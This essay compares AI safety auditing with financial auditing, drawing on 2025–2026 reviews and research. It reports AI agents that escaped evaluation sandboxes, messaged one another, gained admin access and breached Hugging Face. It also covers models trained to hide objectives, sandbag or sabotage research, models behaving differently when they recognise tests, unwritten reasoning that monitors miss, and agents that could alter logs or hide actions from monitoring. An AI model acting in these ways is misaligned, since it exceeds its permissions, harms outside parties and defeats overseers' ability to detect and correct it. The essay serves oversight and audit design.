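OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. An auditor with no expertise in hacking could have spotted the gap by comparing a list of monitored work with a list of all work. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

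The auditor could also have followed up on early reports. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Evaluations resumed after repairs that also erased the messages, which an auditor would have wanted as evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that by the time OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already done so.

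However, an auditor would have had to visit at the right time. The alert that exposed the breach came 54 days after the first unintended internet access, so a single yearly visit on a random date would have had a 15% chance of falling within that period.

The OpenAI incident is also evidence against a fixed failure rate per run. Agents shared what they had found with one another, so one failure made the next more likely. A rate of one in 100,000 measured in April would no longer have been a useful estimate by July.

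Financial auditors grade the severity of a control weakness by what could have happened. OpenAI's models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and in Anthropic's worst case, its models reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business records. An auditor would still have had good grounds to call OpenAI's failure a material weakness, because the models were highly capable and ran without the usual safeguards or any monitoring. Whether Anthropic's failure was a material weakness is more debatable, because its models used only basic techniques but also ran without the usual safeguards.

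### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers can measure how well auditors judge a model's dispositions by planting a bad one and asking auditors to find it. This directly estimates the probability of discovery in DeAngelo's formula. Nobody has such an estimate for audits of financial controls.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

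One failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, but later work supports that conclusion. A human team cannot play the same game twice, so Anthropic researchers gave it to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. The researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

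An Illinois auditor might struggle to get training data, because the developer could argue that she doesn't need it to check compliance with the framework.

### Larger tests of auditing methods

Auditors do best against a model that does not hide its behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, but not to conceal the sabotage, and mixed them with two harmless models. A researcher who does similar work in the company's real audits classified all five correctly in two hours, with help from an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit.

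The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but they were hard to spot among thousands of milder oddities. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An outside auditor who received only the developer's summary would probably have missed two of the three saboteurs.

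*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. The models were also trained not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Adding the most effective tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

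The agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right, which raises these figures. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model might do better. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool reached 87% on some models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but it gave little advantage on the hardest models, which had learned it from examples and had the strongest training against confessing.

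Developers decide which safeguards to apply partly from capability tests, so auditors also need to know whether a model is hiding its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, trained two models to underperform on some tests and three that had odd habits but performed normally. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled the three other models as sandbaggers. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

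In the experiment, training each sandbagger on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. An auditor could therefore measure a model's abilities after such training without deciding whether it had been hiding them. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance might be harder to restore in a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own than in the ones they built.

Complete records are also not enough if the person who made them meant to mislead. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a researcher carry out ten safety projects honestly and then produce 12 sabotaged versions that reached wrong conclusions. He stood in for a future AI system that deliberately undermines its own research. Twenty-five auditors performed 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of working time, the full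 record of files and commands, AI assistance and unlimited computing power.

The auditors fully identified a given act of sabotage 17% of the time. For nearly half of the 33 acts, no one who looked found even part of the sabotage. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, auditors rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. The strongest AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% of the acts, but the sample was too small to be sure that it did better than the human auditors.

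A favourable verdict was weak evidence that a project had not been sabotaged. At one alarm threshold, auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, if half of all projects were sabotaged, as the auditors had been told to assume, 42% of those that passed would still be sabotaged. Ninety minutes is short for an audit, and the saboteur knew the honest results in advance, which made his job easier. But these auditors also knew that sabotage was likely, and a real auditor would have much less reason to suspect it.

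### Why evaluation awareness undermines samples

Audit sampling depends on tested items being representative of untested ones. Selecting an invoice doesn't change it, but a model might act differently if the situation looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness, and it could make the model's behaviour under test unrepresentative of its behaviour elsewhere.

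Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at some unknown rate when it does not. An auditor runs 299 tests, sees no misbehaviour and concludes with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If the model recognised 95% of the tests, only about 15 provided evidence of the rate, and they rule out only a rate of 18% or more. The auditor cannot correct for this unless she knows which tests the model recognised.

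*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses two measures of whether a model recognizes tests. The first is how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning or answers without prompting. The second is how well it can tell records of tests from records of real use when asked. A model might do very well on the second and still never mention a test unprompted, so its silence is weak evidence that it didn't notice one.

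In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported an experiment on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove passages about being tested, and this changed how often the models took covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The same paper cites a 2026 study of models with public weights in which similar edits had little or no effect on the answers.

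Developers now report on evaluation awareness in their system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. The results for Anthropic's models in 2026 include:

- Opus 4.6: suppressing the internal signals of awareness led to modest increases in some bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and had little effect on other tests, according to a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*
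- Mythos Preview: internal signals suggested that the model suspected a test in about 29% of conversations in the main set of behavioural tests, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*
- Mythos 5: Anthropic calls the rates of awareness significant and says that the model does not always put it into words
- Sonnet 5: the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier ones did, according to Anthropic

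Models therefore often recognise tests, but the measured effect on their behaviour is mostly modest. If Mythos Preview had recognised 29% of 299 tests and behaved well in all of them, the auditor's bound would rise only from 1% to 1.4%. This is somewhat reassuring for models that have little to hide, but less so for a model with a harmful aim, which would gain the most from behaving well under test and might leave few signs that it had recognised one.

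Anthropic also raises an innocent explanation for the Opus 4.6 result. Reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and it might do the same with real users.

The measurements may be unreliable. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness. It also notes that many of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

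As one remedy, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes that auditors train a simple program to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the program does better than chance, the model has information that it could use to behave differently in tests, but the auditor would still not know whether the model uses it.

Another remedy is to sample real use, as a financial auditor samples real invoices. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to see the model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research group Transluce, objected that random samples of past use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, because real use gives reliable evidence about common situations but very little about rare and dangerous ones. Steinhardt's group also found that models adapted to the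 person they believed they were talking to and tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but it would still be wise for auditors not to identify themselves to the model.

### How quickly an opinion ages

A financial auditor can rely on last year's test of an automated control if the program has not changed. An earlier test of the barrier isolating an AI model under test is less reliable, because a stronger model can defeat the same barrier. OpenAI began training the model mainly responsible for the July breaches in May or June. An auditor who tested the barrier in April against the best model then available could have given a correct opinion, but it would have been out of date by July.

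Other controls age because developers keep changing them. If important changes come at random, on average once every m months, the chance that nothing important has changed after t months is

P(unchanged) = e^(−t/m)

If a system changes in an important way every two months on average (an invented rate), an audit opinion has a 61% chance of still describing the current system after one month, about as long as an Illinois developer may take to publish its audit report. The chance falls to 5% after six months and 0.2% after a year.

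Parts of an opinion go out of date at different rates. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance and incident response once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the behaviour of deployed systems continuously. A certificate would name the model version and safeguards it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade after a material change. But experts have not agreed on what makes a change material. If a developer updated a classifier every week, its certificate could always be under review, or the developer could describe each update as minor.

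### What continuous monitoring can repair

Monitoring helps most with the problems of delay and small samples. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and evaluation runs that use tools. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By contrast, in May one team's observation took weeks to reach the people who needed it. Software that checks every run also removes the 0.06% problem, provided that it can detect the failures.

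That condition is difficult to verify. The monitors read what a model writes while it works, so they cannot catch reasoning the model doesn't write down. Staff also have to define what the monitors should look for, and OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight.

A monitor that raises no alarms for a year may be missing failures, just as a manager's review that never finds a fictitious supplier may be missing them. The auditor can test this by inserting records of known failures among the real ones and counting how many the monitor flags. If it flags 59 out of 59, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of failures of that kind, but the test doesn't cover kinds she did not think to insert. She also has to check that the monitor covers all the work it should, because in July OpenAI had a good monitor that was not switched on for the evaluations that mattered.

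Finally, monitoring depends on logs that nobody has altered. Bill Wright of Everpure told MeriTalk that auditors of AI companies need records of how models changed and what they did once deployed, and that an attacker who alters the logs can destroy the audit trail. Everpure sells data storage, but his warning is especially relevant to AI companies because an agent with administrator access might be able to change the records of its own conduct. OpenAI's agents gained such access to one of its research clusters in July. An auditor would therefore need a copy of the logs that neither the staff nor the models can edit.

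## What outside reviewers of AI developers have concluded

Illinois will not require audits until 2028, but outsiders already review AI developers' safety claims by agreement with the developers. Many of the published reviews come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that has tested AI models since 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment from developers for this work, though they give it free use of their models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies fund METR.

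This removes one of the conflicts in Gujarat's old system, where factories paid for their own audits. But the developer still chooses its reviewer and need not invite METR back if it dislikes a review.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

In August 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR concluded that GPT-5 and slightly more capable successors were unlikely to be dangerous either by automating AI research or by acquiring resources and evading shutdown.

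METR's conclusion depended partly on what OpenAI told it. METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An accountant would call these answers management representations. Lucas Sato of METR later wrote that the published report left out some of the checklist's details and wording. He said the redactions did not affect the conclusions, but readers could not see exactly what OpenAI had confirmed.

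METR used the same method in November 2025 for a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and explained it more fully. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model or put direct pressure on it in training to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed OpenAI's statements were true without verifying them. It concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement and that another six months of development would also pose low risk if trends held.

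METR examined 81 records of the model's work, including its written reasoning, and found no sign that it had considered underperforming on purpose. If the records were a random sample and METR would have recognised every case, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, that the model considered this in about 4% or more of its work. But METR's screening software had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. The statement about training pressure also matters a great deal, because clean records would prove very little if OpenAI had trained the model not to write down bad intentions. METR itself called its evidence on deliberate underperformance weak.

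METR had about two weeks for the whole evaluation. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing. METR collected new results and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the final text of METR's evaluation. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A listed company has no such right over its auditor's opinion. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI also had to approve the text of a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

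### Anthropic's sabotage report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against human wishes at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's task was to judge the report's argument. This was closer to an attestation than the GPT-5 evaluation was, because Anthropic had made a detailed written claim.

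The work took about ten weeks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the non-public evidence that Anthropic provided, including the unredacted report, an internal review and samples of test data. METR agreed that the risk from the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. It had three significant reservations:

- Opus 4 might pursue a harmful goal without ever writing about it in its reasoning.
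- Evaluation awareness might have distorted Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour more than Anthropic claimed.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

METR did not think any of these changed the main conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

The review also shows why management representations need checking. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report. This looks like an honest mistake, but METR asked for details in only five areas and could easily have missed a similar mistake elsewhere.

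METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee did not substantially contradict the answers. If one in five relevant employees knew of something that substantially contradicted them, a single interview would miss it 80% of the time. METR would need 14 interviews to have a 95% chance of hearing about it, even if it picked people at random and they spoke freely.

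METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 compared with earlier models. These estimates helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. Anthropic redacted the figures from the public version, which METR thought appropriate even though it considered them material to its assessment. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

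### Later reviews by METR

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Opus 4.6, it received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). It reviewed two versions of the report and published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed. Outsiders can therefore see how METR's view changed as Anthropic revised its argument, whereas financial auditors who persuade a client to correct its accounts do not normally publish the first draft.

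METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which an auditor would class as inquiry, the weakest kind of evidence. METR (2026) found the report "inadequate to establish" Anthropic's case. The review also suggests that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, though one example is little evidence of how often it would do so.

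The same month, METR published a joint report on four developers. The developers had no right to approve the text, and METR called this a meaningful improvement. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

METR has also tested the software that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each had one researcher at OpenAI. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the reviewers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws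 that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff and a Redwood researcher investigate on its premises. They agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. An auditor of OpenAI's controls would have needed to answer all three questions.

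OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, for two days each time, to deal with gaps in the data. They started with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300. To test whether these were complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to the record of the agent that had written it. They estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the messages. This is a sound test for missing records, and a financial auditor might do the same with payments.

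The analysis was less reliable. The records were too long for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. A financial auditor would not give this work to someone so closely related to a suspect, but METR had no practical alternative in the six days available.

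METR believes a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved and search the training data, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers, but they spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether it thought important information was missing. METR also edited the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It acknowledged that its judgement calls during drafting and redaction were influenced by the awareness that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, but it stood by its conclusions. This suggests that refusing fees does not make a reviewer fully independent, because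 the reviewer can still face much the same pressure as an auditor who wants to keep a client.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

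Because of the ban on architecture, METR may still have to take Anthropic's word on an important question. METR's 2025 checklist asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next, where it could reason without leaving a record. The answer depends on the model's architecture.

METR's publication terms are better than those of the earlier reviews. Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. However, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

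Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Critics also worry that evaluators will start to identify with the staff around them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that seating evaluators beside staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The risk is real, but evaluators who stay outside miss the conversations in which staff mention problems.

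METR says that since the announcement it has published reviews of two more sections of Anthropic's August report, one on misalignment and one on automated research. Like the 2025 review, both reviews assess arguments that Anthropic wrote.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the four organisations will do:

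- Apollo Research: examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it
- Goodfire: analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment
- METR: assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run
- Transluce: look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Its team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor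 can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but says the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He is right about the promise. An employee who could not read Slack or speak freely to most colleagues would find it hard to notice a problem outside his own project.

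OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for an external auditor to assess whether a company's controls work. METR's work on monitoring is fairly close to such an assessment, but Goodfire's work is not, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If Goodfire helped them fix a model and later assessed that model, it would be checking its own work.

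### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Developers can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The standard covers an organisation's management system: its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records, internal audits and procedures for correcting mistakes. An outside certification body, which the organisation pays, reads documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate applies only to the activities within its stated scope.

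Certification under the standard does not establish that any model is safe. If a developer's framework requires safeguards once a model scores above 80% on a biological weapons test, the certification body would ask whether the developer has a process for setting and reviewing that threshold, and whether staff follow it. The standard does not specify the threshold, and the certification body does not test the model.

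In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, published in The Korea Times, law professor Angela Zhang counts an external "responsible AI" certification among Anthropic's safety efforts, then describes four incidents in which its models gained access to outsiders' computers. The certification and the incidents are compatible, because a company can have a good process for managing risk and still misconfigure a test environment.

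### How the reviews compare with assurance levels

METR does not claim that its 2025 review of Anthropic or its Hugging Face investigation followed an assurance standard. OpenAI told the US broadcaster NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, according to the story carried by Boise State Public Radio. The equivalents in this table are therefore approximate.

| Review | Conclusion | Nearest equivalent | Main difference |
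|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Low risk, if trends hold and OpenAI's statements are true | Limited assurance | METR assumed some essential facts |
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | METR agrees that the risk is low | Limited assurance | No agreed measure of "low" |
| Anthropic's 2026 case on automated research | The report does not establish it | Disclaimer | The fault was in Anthropic's evidence, not METR's access |
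| Hugging Face incident | Answers to seven agreed questions | Agreed-upon procedures | METR also interpreted what it found |
| OpenAI's monitoring software | A list of flaws | Agreed-upon procedures | The reviewers devised their own attacks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The management system meets the standard | Reasonable assurance | It does not cover the safety of a model |

METR stated its agreement with Anthropic positively, as in a clean opinion, rather than reporting that nothing contrary had come to its attention. But much of its evidence came from Anthropic's documents and answers, which would not support reasonable assurance. METR has stronger evidence about what models can do, since it had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempt 170 tasks, which is much closer to re-performance than to inquiry.

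The certificate comes closest to reasonable assurance because the certification body works from published criteria. No comparable criteria exist for judging whether the risk of catastrophe is "very low", so two competent reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree.

METR is more open about the weaknesses in its work than financial auditors, who seldom disclose in a clean opinion where they relied on substitute evidence. METR told readers which of OpenAI's statements it had taken on trust, and that OpenAI could have blocked its conclusions. A careful reader can allow for these limits, but someone who sees only the headline "low risk" will probably assume that METR checked more than it did.

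## Proposals for how AI safety audits should work

METR can review an AI developer's safety claims only if the developer gives it access. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, would instead make outside audits compulsory through securities law. In The Korea Times in November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing, she proposed rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for critical AI safety controls. The rules could require continuous oversight, regular assessments by independent auditors, and regulatory scrutiny of material weaknesses.

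Zhang thinks the public has not united behind AI safety rules partly because safety failures have had no direct financial consequences. Stock market listings could change this, since people's savings and pensions would then depend on AI companies' share prices, and an accident, lawsuit or investigation could make those shares worthless. She also attributes the Claude models' break-ins to organisational failures, which securities regulators already try to prevent.

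Lawmakers who took this approach could build on existing institutions. Many listed companies already publish an auditor's opinion on their controls every year. The PCAOB inspects those auditors, though its inspectors would need to learn a great deal about AI.

However, the rules would not apply to a developer that stays private, and they might not apply to a newly listed one for years. Under the SEC's pending proposal, a company would need an attestation of its financial controls only after filing public reports for 60 months. If Congress added safety controls to that requirement, a developer could go five years after listing without an audit of its financial or safety controls. Congress could set an earlier start date for safety controls to avoid this delay.

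### Material to investors or to the public

Zhang does not define a material weakness in a safety control. For financial controls, an error is material if it is large enough to matter to investors. A safety audit could keep that test or judge materiality by harm to the public, and the same weakness can be material under one test but not the other.

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its auditor treats a loss of $3 billion as material to investors. For the public, the auditor borrows the Illinois definition of a catastrophe, which includes an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. (The company and the dollar figures are invented.) The auditor finds two weaknesses:

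- The software that blocks dangerous requests could start blocking harmless ones too. Large customers might leave, costing the company $4 billion. This is material to investors, but nobody would be hurt.
- The same software misses some requests for help with hacking. There is a reasonable possibility that a criminal will use the model to shut down hospital computers, killing 60 people and causing $1.5 billion of damage. Even if the developer paid for all the damage, the bill would be only half the investor threshold.

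An auditor who considered only that bill could give a clean opinion despite the second weakness. Zhang could reply that the scandal would cost shareholders far more than the damage itself. If the share price fell by 10%, they would lose $50 billion. This is a good reply for many accidents, so investors and the public would often want the same controls.

This argument is less convincing for the worst accidents, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a weakness at a company worth $500 billion creates a 1% chance per year of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The expected loss to society is $50 billion a year, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $5 billion. A repair that cost $10 billion a year would therefore cost shareholders more than it saved them, even though it would be well worth the money for society.

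The likelihood part of the definition also needs to change. An auditor would probably call a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster remote, so the weakness behind it would not be material however many people might die. If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A definition written for the public should therefore set a lower likelihood threshold when the possible harm is greater.

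Auditors cannot reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% one. Regulators could avoid this problem by listing failures that always indicate a material weakness, as fraud of any size by senior managers does in a financial audit. A model breaking into an outside system during testing would be a good candidate for the list. The Claude incidents would then have counted as signs of a material weakness, whatever the value of the few hundred rows of someone else's data.

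### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees "low risk" in a review cannot tell how much checking supports that rating. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the organisation AVERI, proposes that every audit report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
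| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, with and without its safety filters; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests and the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; training logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Repeats of some of the company's own tests; a check that the audited model is the one in use | Secret training runs; problems outside the sample | Early to mid-2026 |
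| AAL-3, high | Years; every model, system and decision | Continuous monitoring; computing records that account for every large training run | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

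Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable. AAL-2 still needed standard methods and better protection for trade secrets. Their dates for the top two levels assume large investments. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

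The biggest practical difference is between the first two levels. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, which can reveal that the company did sloppy work or reported only its favourable test results. But an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her.

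The higher levels also cover more of the company. The paper warns that an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about its developer, for several reasons:

- A riskier model may exist elsewhere, such as an internal version with wider permissions than the public one.
- The developer may change the system after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool.
- Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together.
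- The public product may be secure while the model's weights are poorly guarded, and a thief could run a stolen model without any safeguards.

METR's team at Anthropic goes beyond AAL-2 in some ways, since it has employee-level access and takes no money from the company. But AAL-3 requires full access to every model, and METR cannot see the models' architecture. AAL-3 would also take more people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents.

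A drawback of the scale is that it grades audits by access and effort rather than by how often auditors find problems. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors had complete records but fully identified only 17% of the acts of sabotage. A defender of the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* could answer that access is at least observable, while nobody knows the detection rate of a real audit. Researchers could estimate detection rates by planting known faults and counting how many of them auditors find at each level of the scale. Until they do, a "high assurance" rating mainly means that the auditor could look anywhere.

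The assurance level describes only the auditor's confidence, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Some readers will also misread "high assurance" as "very safe".

### The dispute over competing verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private verifiers would judge the largest developers' safeguards. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI. It wants the government to set a single standard of adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk and to license several verifiers that compete to develop better methods. If a verifier's work failed in practice, the government could revoke its licence. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says this would make verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

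Scholl, responding to an earlier article by Freedman, expects verifiers to meet the government's minimum and otherwise compete on speed and cost. In some markets customers prevent this. A person buying a building usually wants a strict fire inspection, because a fire could kill her. But someone buying an AI service may prefer a lightly checked one with more features, since much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

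He also compares Fathom's plan with a similar one by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Fathom's verifiers could only refuse certification, and would lose a paying client by doing so.

Scholl's main worry is that penalties for bad verifiers would come too late, as they did for the credit rating agencies. Suppose a verifier earns an extra $5 million a year by being lenient and would lose $50 million if the government revoked its licence. If the chance of exposure is 4% a year, the expected loss is $2 million, so leniency pays. (These figures are invented.)

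Fathom's best reply is that the government can revoke a licence without waiting for a catastrophe. Government testers might show that a verified model was unsafe by breaking a safeguard that the verifier had approved. If regular testing raised the chance of exposure to 20%, the expected loss would be $10 million and leniency would no longer be profitable. The argument between Fathom and Scholl therefore depends largely on whether the government would do this testing and act on the results.

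Fathom also wants the government to have more tools to make developers close gaps early, rather than only when a catastrophe is imminent. This partly concedes Scholl's point about timing, although it concerns penalties for developers rather than verifiers. Germer (2026) warns in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the bill would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

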